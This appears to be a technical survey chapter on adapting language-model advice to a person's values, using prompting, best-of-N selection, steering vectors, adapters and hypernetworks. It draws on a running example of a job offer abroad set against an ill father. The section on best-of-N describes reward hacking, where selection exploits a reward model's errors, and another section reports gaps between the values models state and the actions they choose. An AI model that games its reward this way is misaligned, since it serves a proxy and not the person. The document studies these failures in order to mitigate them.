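A more basic objection is that some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that representing values with a utility function neglects this possibility. Suppose the woman can't say whether going or staying is better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary should make her choose the job. If she still can't decide at the higher salary, the options weren't equal, and assigning weights to produce a total for each would assume a comparison she hasn't made.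 The system would then represent her values more accurately by explaining what she would gain and lose than by recommending the option with the higher total.

### When people don't act on their stated values

Suppose the woman says that family comes first but has twice chosen work over a family commitment. She may have had good reasons each time, or she may not live by her stated values. Such gaps between values and behaviour are common. Van den Berg and colleagues reviewed studies of general moral values and specific behaviour, and found that significant correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. Values therefore explained at best 4% to 9% of the differences in what people did.

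Van den Berg and colleagues explain the weak link between values and behaviour by dividing a moral decision into four stages. A person has to notice that a value is at stake, judge which action is right, form the intention to do it and carry it out. The woman could fail to act on her concern for her father at any stage. She might not realise how ill he is, or she might decide to visit and then let a deadline get in the way. In the researchers' surveys, general values were poor predictors of behaviour such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. Values worded for the specific context predicted it somewhat better, which is a reason to ask her what she values in decisions about her father as well as in life generally.

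*Balancing novelty and familiarity* describes a proposal that people act more consistently on values they consider highly important. If this is right, choosing targets from the top of her profile makes sense.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) compared people's answers to an older version of Schwartz's questionnaire with their choices in more than 100 dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma had four possible actions, each serving a different value. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41 for the 47 people in the analysis. This figure appears to be based on group averages, so it doesn't show how well a questionnaire predicts one person's choices. When the same dilemma appeared twice, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, which limits how accurate any prediction could be.

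A weak link between values and behaviour is a serious problem for predicting what the woman will do, but less so for advising her. She may want advice because she finds it hard to live by her values. So Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a reasonable case for following her questionnaire answers, provided she still endorses them when she sees what they imply for the job.

### Whether language models act on the values they state

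Language models can show a similar gap, but the main studies measure values that the models state as their own and don't test whether a model follows a user's values.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They first prompted seven models to rate their agreement with each value in each setting and then, in a separate task, to choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each prompt.

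The answers did not match in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations of setting and value. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches and GPT-3.5-turbo the most. In one case, a model's first answer rejected social power as a value at work in India, but the action it then selected was to make decisions for the whole team.

Shen and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the average F1 score. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores look worse than the mismatch rates because they depend on how well the two tasks match when a model rejects a value, and models rejected only 20% to 30% of values. Random answers would score about 0.3. GPT-3.5-turbo scored below that largely because it often chose the action that expressed a value it had rejected.

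Errors in the test materials may also explain some of the gap. People from the relevant countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed or opposed the intended value. The remaining 12% is not much smaller than the mismatch rates. The study shows that models' statements are an imperfect guide to their choices, but the paper's term, "substantial misalignment", is too strong for a gap of this size.

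Choosing between two prepared actions is also easier than writing advice. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone needs guidance. For each situation, a model classified each of Schwartz's 10 original values as one that advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on. It then wrote a response, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and other models identified the values in it. The F1 scores below are for the same 500 situations.

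| Model | Immediate response | After reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. GPT-4o's reasoning often included stimulation, power and achievement, but its advice then left them out. If the woman's colleague ranked achievement highly, a model's reasoning might include this and its advice to him might still leave it out.

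But a response can get a low score without going against the model's stated values. Rakshit and colleagues treated a value missing from a response as neutral. If a model said that advice should encourage six values and its response focused on the two most important, the other four would count as mismatches. Good advice often leaves things out, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule is designed to do.

One experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to a personalised system's task. They told four models which value to follow and asked them to pick the matching action from four options. The models were right 89% of the time on average, but about 84% of the time for achievement and benevolence. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers told the models to answer as a person who strongly held the value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The woman's question is harder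 because two of her values matter and favour different actions.

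## Making the model's output follow the values

Suppose the system has chosen self-direction and caring as the target values for the woman's question about the job abroad. To make the response follow them, a developer can change the input to the base model (the shared language model before it is adapted to her), choose among the responses it generates, or change its internal states or weights.

| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs |
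|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | Ordinary access to the model |
| Best-of-N selection | Which response she sees | A reward model |
| Guided decoding | The choice of each word | A reward model, and access to the next-word probabilities |
| Activation steering | The model's internal states | Access to those states, and contrasting pairs of responses |
| Adapter | The model's weights | Access to the weights, and training pairs or her history |

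### Prompting with the whole profile or the target values

The simplest method is to describe the person's values in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared a prompt containing the whole profile with one containing only the target values and a few relevant values that the person ranks low. The shorter prompt makes the two target values easier to pick out, because the full profile lists them with 17 others. Responses matched people's profiles less well when the prompt left out the low-ranked values.

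Adding one line to a prompt can have a large effect on the values a model expresses. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had a small open model continue 1,000 everyday conversations. For each of Schwartz's 10 original values, they asked first for just a short response, then for one that aligned with the named value. A classifier checked whether the value appeared in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The score for self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but the score for conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54.

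The classifier was inaccurate, though. It chose the correct label out of three for self-direction only 52% of the time. The score also measures only whether a value appears in the text, not whether the advice changed.

A fixed description can also be wrong for a particular request. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) describe a PRISM user who preferred a neutral summary of a dispute over wedding invitations but a detailed story about an insurance claim. Their method starts from a list of attributes such as "concise", "empathetic" and "principled". For each of the user's past choices, it selects a few attributes to add to the prompt, one at a time, each time picking the one that most raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For a new request, the method finds the most similar past request and puts that request's attributes in the prompt.

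This method requires the probability that the model gives to a particular text, which some companies' services don't reveal. It also depends on finding the right past request. The question about the job abroad might look most like an old one about negotiating a salary, and the attributes from that request could leave out how she likes to discuss her family.

Prompts can also change content that should stay the same. In *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote existing responses to fit a target set of value scores, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the original meaning survived. GPT-4o mini scored 0.84 with a simple instruction. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 with detailed rules, although its rewrites tended to fit the target values slightly better than those of most other models. If a rewrite emphasised caring but dropped the deadline for accepting the job,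 the woman would be better off with the ordinary response.

### Which values a prompt can move

The largest study of prompting for values is *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten models and 32 values, duties and rights. Each prompt described a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected one of these. The model answered questions as that person, such as whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity.

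A judge model scored each answer by ranking it among texts whose positions on a scale from −10 to 10 were already known. Kim and colleagues used rankings because direct ratings were unstable. Different models rating the same texts disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed a value, compared with 29% when they ranked the texts against each other. The effect of a prompt is the answer's score minus the score of the model's ordinary answer.

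Conformity barely moved in either direction, which agrees with Abbo and Belpaeme's result. Hedonism was easy to increase, but it was hard to make models reject it. Security mostly moved downwards, probably because the ordinary answers already supported it strongly. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most, while Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly moved on values such as benevolence, even when the prompt described someone who strongly rejected them. In one published example, Claude declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. Part of the difference therefore comes from safety training rather than an inability to express the value. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

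When a prompt named two similar values, their effects roughly added up. If it asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answer shifted in about the intended proportion. When the two values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When the prompt named five values, the one marked "strongly values" dominated. Values the prompt rejected usually weakened without reversing. A value that conflicted with the dominant one could weaken even when the prompt asked for slightly more of it.

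This matters for the woman because Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt describes both of her targets as things she strongly values. If the model treats them as opposed in her situation, its defaults may determine which one prevails. Stating different strengths for the two values might help, but *VALUEFLOW* suggests the weaker one could then almost disappear. The study also tested models speaking as a person with certain values, which may differ from advising such a person.

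Kim and colleagues also used value profiles to predict the survey answers of 22 demographic groups. Compared with prompts that just named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 57.8% for Phi-4, but only from 57.5% to 58.2% for GLM-4. A profile can therefore add information to a prompt, although group averages don't measure how well it represents one person.

### The distribution a reward defines

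A reward model lets the developer specify the balance in numbers. The system should favour responses with a high reward for her, but it should also stay fairly close to the base model, which has learned to write coherent and mostly sensible text. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the base model writes response *y*, let *r*(*y*) be her reward for it, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the personalised system writes it. The developer wants the *q* that maximises

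Σ q(y) r(y) − b Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the base model and is zero only when the two are identical. The number *b* sets how heavily a given distance is penalised.

To find the best *q*, write *r*(*y*) as *b* ln(e^(r(y)/b)) and combine the two sums:

−b Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / (p(y) e^(r(y)/b)) )

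The products p(y) e^(r(y)/b) are not yet probabilities, because they don't add up to one. Dividing each by their total, *Z*, gives a distribution *q**, and the expression becomes

b ln Z − b Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The remaining sum is another divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *q**. The best distribution is therefore

q*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/b) / Z

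Suppose the base model would give the woman one of three responses.

| Response | Base probability | Her reward | Probability at b = 1 | Probability at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Turn it down | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ask the employer to wait six months | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At *b* = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each product by their total, 2.15, gives the fourth column. Halving *b* squares the exponential factors, so the third response becomes by far the most likely.

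A model that always gave the third response would get the highest reward, 2, but its distance from the base model would be ln 10, or about 2.3, so its overall score at *b* = 1 would be −0.3. The unchanged base model scores 0.5, and the distribution in the table scores 0.77.

Doubling all of a person's rewards has the same effect as halving *b*. PReF gives larger weights to someone with firm priorities, so it moves the system further from the base model for that person. With LoRe, the developer has to set the strength for everyone by choosing *b*.

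### Best-of-N selection

No system can sample from this distribution exactly, because calculating *Z* would require summing over every response the model could write. Best-of-*N* selection is a simple approximation. The base model writes *N* responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The developer can do this without access to the language model's weights.

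In the example, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of four responses suggests asking the employer to wait, so the system returns that suggestion 34% of the time.

| Response | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Turn it down | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Ask the employer to wait six months | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Choosing the best of four responses gives the third option about the same probability as *b* = 1, and choosing the best of ten gives it about the same as *b* = 0.5. The other two probabilities differ from the ideal ones because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would produce the same table, so how strongly she prefers one response to another doesn't affect the result.

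Soft best-of-N corrects this by picking among the *N* responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is a response's reward and a larger λ favours high rewards more strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes drawing *N* itself at random from a Poisson distribution and returning the response with the highest reward. This method has only one setting to adjust and, under a standard simplifying assumption about the rewards, comes very close to the ideal distribution.

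All these versions can return only what the base model writes. If one in 1,000 of its responses suggests asking the employer to wait, a pool of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing that suggestion. This limit also offers some protection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound on how far best-of-N can move from the base model, ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. The bound is 1.4 for 10 responses and 3.2 for 64, so generating about six times as many responses little more than doubles it.

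### When selection exploits the reward model's errors

A reward model only estimates what she wants, so picking the response with the highest score favours responses that the model scores too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. If 10 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 64 responses, it will be about 2.3 points too high.

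The effect is more harmful when the errors have a common cause. The woman's choices may have trained the reward model to give higher scores to responses that mention her father. The top scorer among four candidates may be the one that treats his illness most seriously, while the top scorer among 64 may mention him in every sentence and never discuss the job.

Khalaf and colleagues call this reward hacking. As selection gets stronger, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality the developer wants rises and then falls. They prove that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-N, the true reward changes direction at most once as *N* grows, so it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before it rises. They give an algorithm that finds the best setting, but it needs examples with known true rewards, and a developer with ten choices from the woman has almost none to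 spare. Her personal reward probably also contains larger errors than one fitted to thousands of people's choices, which is a reason to keep *N* small or *b* large.

Other remedies help somewhat. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot-control models. A moderate setting worked better than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of error.

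Personalisation adds another danger, because a reward model may be accurate about general quality but wrong about the person. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write up to 64 responses to each request in nine datasets. The tasks included writing headlines, paraphrasing tweets, answering long questions and explaining recommendations. They scored each response by how closely its wording overlapped with what the user had actually written for that request.

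An ideal selector, which used this score to choose, kept finding better matches as the number of responses rose to 64. Four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse, even though they were given the user's profile. On short texts, the best of them stopped improving by 16 responses, and on long answers it never beat generating a single response with no selection. With 64 responses, it achieved less than 12% of the possible gain on eight of the nine datasets.

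A small ranking network with about 3 million parameters kept choosing better responses as the pool grew. It scores each response using the internal states that the language model has already computed for the request, the profile and that response. Ma and colleagues trained it on pools of 64 responses labelled by their overlap with what users wrote. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pools did even better, so the general reward models failed mainly because of what they had learned to reward.

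Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model can already write well-personalised responses and that the hard part is picking them out. The ideal selector's scores overstate this ability, because the highest of 64 varying scores will exceed the highest of four even if some of the variation is luck. A second measure of overlap agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools, which is far more than chance but means that "best" depends heavily on the measure. The ranker's advantage over the reward models is stronger evidence, since it also held on the second measure. But overlap in wording mostly reflects style, and none of these tests shows that the ranker could choose between advice to stay and advice to go.

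### Guiding each word

Guided decoding applies the reward while the model generates its response, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To follow the ideal distribution exactly, the system would have to consider every possible continuation after each candidate token, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Guided methods therefore estimate the reward from the unfinished response. This is hard early on, because an opening such as "Before you decide" doesn't show whether the advice will favour her father or her career.

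Ma and colleagues' version intervenes only when the model's probabilities for the next token are spread over many tokens. It then calculates which change in the model's internal state would most raise the ranker's score, converts that change into adjustments to the token probabilities, and picks the token that is now most likely.

Guidance was about as good as picking the best of two to four complete responses for short texts and long answers. It was no better than the best of one or two for explaining recommendations, and worse than a single ordinary response for news headlines. Guidance therefore gave only a modest part of the gain from selection, though it required generating just one response.

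### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations in some of the model's layers. This requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

To make a vector for caring, the developer collects pairs of responses in which one strongly expresses caring and the other doesn't. The model reads them all, and the developer averages the activations separately for each side. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

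v = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻)

If the average activations were (3, 1) with caring and (1, 2) without it, the vector *v* would be (2, −1). Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. As the model writes, the system adds α*v* to the activations in the chosen layers, where α sets the strength of the change.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their pairs from scenarios with two responses, each defending a different value. They had language models check that both responses were reasonable and that each clearly expressed its intended value. Without these checks, a vector could represent tone or length instead of the value.

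Steering a model too strongly ruins its text. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu tried to bring a small Llama model's toxicity closer to that of the responses people preferred in PRISM. Steering with one shared vector at a strength of 0.3 moved it 31% closer on average. At a strength of 2.0, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from about 8 to more than 48,000, and the model repeated itself in loops. Diaconescu attributes this sharp collapse to the vector's effects building up, because each new token depends on earlier activations that the vector has already altered.

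The thesis also built a personal vector for each user as a weighted sum of four shared vectors, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. The better of two ways of setting the weights shifted the model's probabilities towards the user's preferred response in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Its advantage over the other versions was within sampling error. When a user's positive and negative weights cancelled out, the resulting vector was very short and barely changed the model.

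Simply adding the vectors for several values can also make them interfere with each other or make the text less fluent. *VIAS* (2026) lists earlier methods designed to prevent this. One adjusts each vector's strength as the model writes, another replaces addition with logical operations such as "and", and a third builds a single direction for all the preferences together.

Part of the difficulty is that combining vectors can weaken the push towards each value. If a developer limits the total push to keep the text fluent, two vectors at right angles can each have 71% of the full strength, and five can each have only 45%. If the vectors for self-direction and caring point partly in opposite directions, they also weaken each other. When two vectors of equal length are 120 degrees apart, their sum pushes only half as far towards each value as one vector would alone. This may be why Poole and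 Jahanbakhsh found that using more than two vectors diluted the effect.

*VIAS* notes that steering towards one value can also shift related values. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares the directions of the vectors with Schwartz's circle and measures how each vector affects the other values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh see this spillover as an advantage, because two vectors can also promote neighbouring values that the system had no room to target. It would be less helpful if steering towards caring also made the response more deferential to family tradition, which the woman may not want.

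A vector may not be specific to its intended target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scored every response for two rival ethical frameworks and found that the vector for one could replace the vector for the other. The vectors may capture something both frameworks share, such as explicit moral reasoning. Measuring only the intended framework would not have revealed this, so a developer who steers towards caring should also measure self-direction. Kim and colleagues also found that steering through activations gave limited control over how strongly a response expressed a value.

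### Adapters trained on contrasting pairs

An adapter changes the model's behaviour through its weights. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, to each original weight matrix *W*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, and the developer can remove or exchange them without changing the base model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train an adapter on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the ideal distribution in reverse. Yu and colleagues show how rearranging that formula gives the reward that any change to the model implies:

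r(y) = b ln(q(y)/p(y)) + b ln Z

The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same request, so they have the same *Z*, and the last term cancels. In the example with *b* = 1, the probability of asking the employer to wait rose from 0.10 to 0.34, and the probability of taking the job fell from 0.60 to 0.28. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.23 and −0.77. They differ by 2, as the original rewards did.

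For a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, DPO therefore calculates

d = b [ ln(q(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − ln(q(y⁻)/p(y⁻)) ]

and minimises the same penalty as a reward model, ln(1 + e^(−d)). A new adapter changes nothing, so *d* starts at 0 and the model gives each choice a probability of 50%. Training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the base model.

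Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of Schwartz's values, using pairs of responses in which the chosen one strongly expressed the value and the rejected one did not. Nobody has to supply personal training data, because the system uses a person's profile only to decide which adapters to apply. But everyone who has caring as a target gets the same adapter, and therefore the same idea of caring.

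An adapter trained on the person's past messages could learn what she herself means by care, if the messages show it. It would also learn whatever else they have in common, such as their length or her mood when she wrote them. It needs further training whenever her values change.

Training can also change values that the developer did not intend to change. Chen and colleagues found that training three models on apparently neutral material about mathematics, medicine and law changed the values in their answers. They propose leaving the base model frozen and training a second, smaller model to rewrite its responses. They reward the rewriter for matching a target set of value scores and for preserving the original meaning. The trained rewriter preserved more meaning than any of the prompted models, with a score of 0.87. Its match with the target values improved only slightly, from 0.67 before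 training to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

Rewriting the base model's answer is a sensible way to protect facts, but it can also leave in place advice that should change. If the base model advised the woman to take the job, a rewriter trained to preserve meaning would have difficulty advising her to stay.

### Hypernetworks that write an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork produces an adapter for a new person without any training on her data. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, start with a written summary of the user and a few relevant items from her history. A frozen network turns this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes this list and a label for one part of the language model, and outputs the matrices *A* and *B* for that part. Repeating this for every part produces a complete adapter.

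To train the hypernetwork, the system generates an adapter for one of many training users, inserts it into the language model and measures how well the model predicts that user's later behaviour. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error. Tan and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. The overlap scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how much the model's output overlaps with what the user wrote.

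| Method | Accuracy on classification | Overlap on writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 0.207 |
| Shared adapter, no information about the user | 52.2% | 0.214 |
| Summary of the user in the prompt | 56.5% | 0.214 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.224 |
| Adapter trained on the user's history | 56.8% | 0.221 |
| Adapter written by the hypernetwork | 58.0% | 0.244 |

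Comparison with the shared adapter shows that most of the hypernetwork's gain didn't come from practice at the tasks. But the averages combine mixed results across tasks. For sorting news articles, a summary in the prompt reached 76.1% and the hypernetwork 71.6%, and the summary also worked better for writing reviews.

The hypernetwork can use only the profile and what it learned from other people. Adding training users barely helped unless they were also more varied, so the hypernetwork may work poorly for someone with unusual values. The tasks also measure little about values, since a system that can predict how the woman would tag a film may still fail to predict what she would give up for her father.

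### Whether the weights must keep learning

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) argues that prompting a frozen model can never capture a person well. He proposes giving each person a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, and keeps updating its weights as it learns more about them.

He argues that even a prompt of millions of tokens can't hold every relevant email, book and conversation from someone's life, and a search tool can't retrieve what nobody thought to search for. He also argues that examples in a prompt mostly help a model find a solution it learned during training, so more examples won't help if the model never learned to represent someone like this user. In his view, training models to act as a helpful assistant makes this worse by pulling every response towards one personality. Finally, if the woman spends an hour explaining to a frozen model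 what she means by care, she will have to explain it again in the next conversation unless someone stores the explanation and puts it back in the prompt.

His main evidence is his impression that GPT-3 understood his writing better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is far more capable and was trained on much more of his work. This is one writer's judgment about style, and he is an unusual test case because he is prolific and has a distinctive voice.

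Gwern favours a remedy called dynamic evaluation, a technique from the 2010s. After processing new text, the model updates its weights to predict that text better. Mixing in a little older data keeps it from losing its other abilities. The system would also ask the user questions when it was uncertain and learn permanently from the answers. Gwern estimates that this would cost more than three times as much as ordinary use. He also acknowledges that models often generalise worse from facts learned through training than from the same facts in a prompt. He suggests having the model first paraphrase and analyse new material, so that it learns each point in several forms.

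Tan and colleagues' results give Gwern's view some support. The hypernetwork's adapters did better on average than putting a user's whole history in the prompt, by half a point on classification and 0.02 on writing. But the adapters trained directly on each user, which are closer to Gwern's proposal, did slightly worse than the whole history in the prompt. Ma and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against his conclusion, because a frozen model given a profile often produced a response close to what the user would write, which a better selector could pick out. These studies used models with 7 billion parameters that received their personal data once, so they don't test his central claim, which is about large models that keep learning for months or years.

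Gwern himself suggests that differences in personality and moral values may amount to only kilobits of information if the encoding is good enough. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, so even an inefficient prose description should fit easily in a prompt. This makes the space argument much weaker for values than for imitating someone's writing or using everything they know. For the woman's question, a short account of what she means by care may be more useful than years of her emails, provided the model can apply it.

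Emulating her also differs from advising her. She is torn about the job, and a perfect imitation of her would reproduce her indecision. Gwern wants the model to produce what its user would have produced, only better, but her past messages may not show what "better" means in a decision she has never faced.

Weights that keep changing are also harder to check. In a position paper, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that current evaluations treat AI systems as fixed at release and therefore miss how they behave as they keep learning. A personal model could pass every test and then learn from a month when the woman was exhausted and resented looking after her father. Gwern proposes keeping a permanent log of everything the model learns from. A developer could then retrain the model without that month, but someone would first have to notice that its advice had changed.

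## What each method costs in storage, computation and delay

Personalisation takes storage, computation and time when the developer trains the parts that all users share, when each user is added, and when the system answers each request. A method can seem efficient just because it moves work from one of these stages to another. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three stages to compare methods on models small enough to run on a phone. In its comparison, putting examples from the user in the prompt takes almost no resources per user but slows every answer. A private adapter, trained on one person's data, answers quickly but takes the most resources to add. A hypernetwork takes the most resources to train, but afterwards it needs few resources to add each user and answers quickly.

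The same division works for the other methods.

| Method | Once | For each user | For each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | Almost nothing | A few kilobytes of text | Reading the profile |
| Best-of-N selection | Training a reward model | A few weights | Writing and scoring N responses |
| Activation steering | Making 19 vectors from contrasting pairs | 19 scores | One addition per token in each chosen layer |
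| One adapter per value | Training 19 adapters | 19 scores | Applying one or two adapters |
| Private adapter | Little | Training, and several megabytes | Loading and applying the user's adapter |
| Hypernetwork | Training a large second network | Running that network once | Applying the adapter, or generating a new one |
| Small user code | Training a bank of shared parts | A short fit, and a few bytes | Choosing and combining shared parts |

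### Storage

Systems usually store each parameter of an adapter in two bytes, so the total is

bytes = 2 × (shared parameters + users × parameters per user)

The base model is extra, but every method needs it.

*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives storage figures for a 7-billion-parameter model. A private adapter has 4.19 million parameters and takes up 8.38 MB, so adapters for a million users take up 8.38 TB. The paper's own method, LINEUP, stores eight numbers (16 bytes) per user, which comes to 16 MB for a million users, plus a shared part of 151 MB.

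Poole and Jahanbakhsh's approach of training one adapter per value is about as compact. If each adapter had 4.19 million parameters, all 19 would take about 159 MB. Each user's 19 scores would add only 38 bytes.

Other recent methods need more than this for each user. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps a 6.2 MB adapter and about 0.3 MB of past interactions. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a personal prefix of about 32,000 numbers, which the model reads as if they were eight extra tokens at the start of the prompt. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) writes facts about the user into a few rows of a memory table inside the model, which takes 88 KB for 100 facts.

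| Method | Shared part | Per user | 1,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapters | 13 MB | 8.38 MB | 8.4 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Kim and Kim | None | 6.5 MB | 6.5 GB | 6.5 TB |
| Li, 100 facts each | In the base model | 88 KB | 88 MB | 88 GB |
| Cao and colleagues | 410 MB | 66 KB | 476 MB | 66 GB |
| Hypernetwork | 615 MB | None | 615 MB | 615 MB |
| 19 value adapters | 159 MB | 38 bytes | 159 MB | 197 MB |
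| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 151 MB | 167 MB |

Processor memory is a tighter limit than disk space. The million private adapters take up 8.4 TB, which fits on one large drive, but an adapter has to be in the processor's own memory when the model uses it. A chip with 80 GB of memory that holds an 8-billion-parameter model has room for at most about 7,600 private adapters, fewer than 1% of the million. The system has to fetch the others when their owners send a request, and serving many adapters at once requires specialised software. Nineteen value adapters could stay in memory permanently.

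Some of the per-user figures also leave out data that the method needs. Cao and colleagues store a list of 4,096 numbers for every past record, so the model can find the records relevant to a request. For a user with 1,000 records, these lists take 8.2 MB, about as much as a private adapter. LINEUP needs a 256-number summary of the user's history, which adds 512 bytes if the system stores it. A hypernetwork stores no parameters per user but needs each user's profile or history to generate the adapter.

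LINEUP and the value adapters need similar amounts of storage for a million users. The woman with the job offer could read and correct her 19 scores, but not LINEUP's eight numbers.

Li's rows are far smaller than the 14.2 MB adapter in the same comparison, but they suit facts better than values. The model uses a row only when the text contains the exact words under which the system stored the fact. That could work for the name of her father's doctor, but her wish to be there for him should affect requests in any wording. The model also can't reliably chain the rows. On questions that required two stored facts, it answered 91% correctly when the question ended in the words that trigger the second fact, but 13% when it ended in other words. Li partly solves this with one shared adapter that teaches the model to reason with stored facts. The method also requires a base model trained with such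 a memory table from the start, and the largest that Li trained has 1.2 billion parameters.

### How much of a private adapter is personal

LINEUP can store so little per user because different users' adapters have a lot in common. Sui and colleagues trained an adapter for each user separately. They extracted 32 common directions, out of about 4,100 possible ones, from one group of users' adapters and tested them on other users' adapters. On four tasks, the 32 directions captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the energy in the other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Energy here is the sum of the squared changes an adapter makes to the model's weights.

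The 54% to 68% overlap partly reflects what users share and partly comes from training on the same task, so it isn't a direct measure of how alike people are. Directions learned from random groupings of the data, instead of from real users, also captured a substantial share, but real users' directions captured 14 to 21 percentage points more.

The researchers also tested whether the same adjustment helps with all of a user's requests. For each request, they measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would improve the model's answer. The directions' rankings were more similar across one person's requests than across different people's. For sorting news articles, the average rank correlation was 0.40 between requests from the same person and 0.06 between requests from different people. For tagging films, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. But differences between one user's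 requests still accounted for 61.3% of the variation on news and 82.7% on films.

A private adapter can't follow this variation, because it changes the model's weights in the same way for every request, whether the woman asks about the job abroad or how to split the cost of a carer.

LINEUP therefore trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many users at once. For a new user, the system uses her history to pick 4 or 16 candidates, depending on the task. For each request, it combines four of them, with weights that depend on her history and the request. Her eight-number code adds a personal correction to the model's internal states in one to three layers. The system calculates a first version of the code from her history and refines it in ten training steps, without changing anything shared.

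Sui and colleagues compared LINEUP with eight alternatives on six tasks, three of them scored by overlap with the user's own text.

| Task | Not personalised | One past item in the prompt | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Sorting news (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Rating products (average error in stars) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
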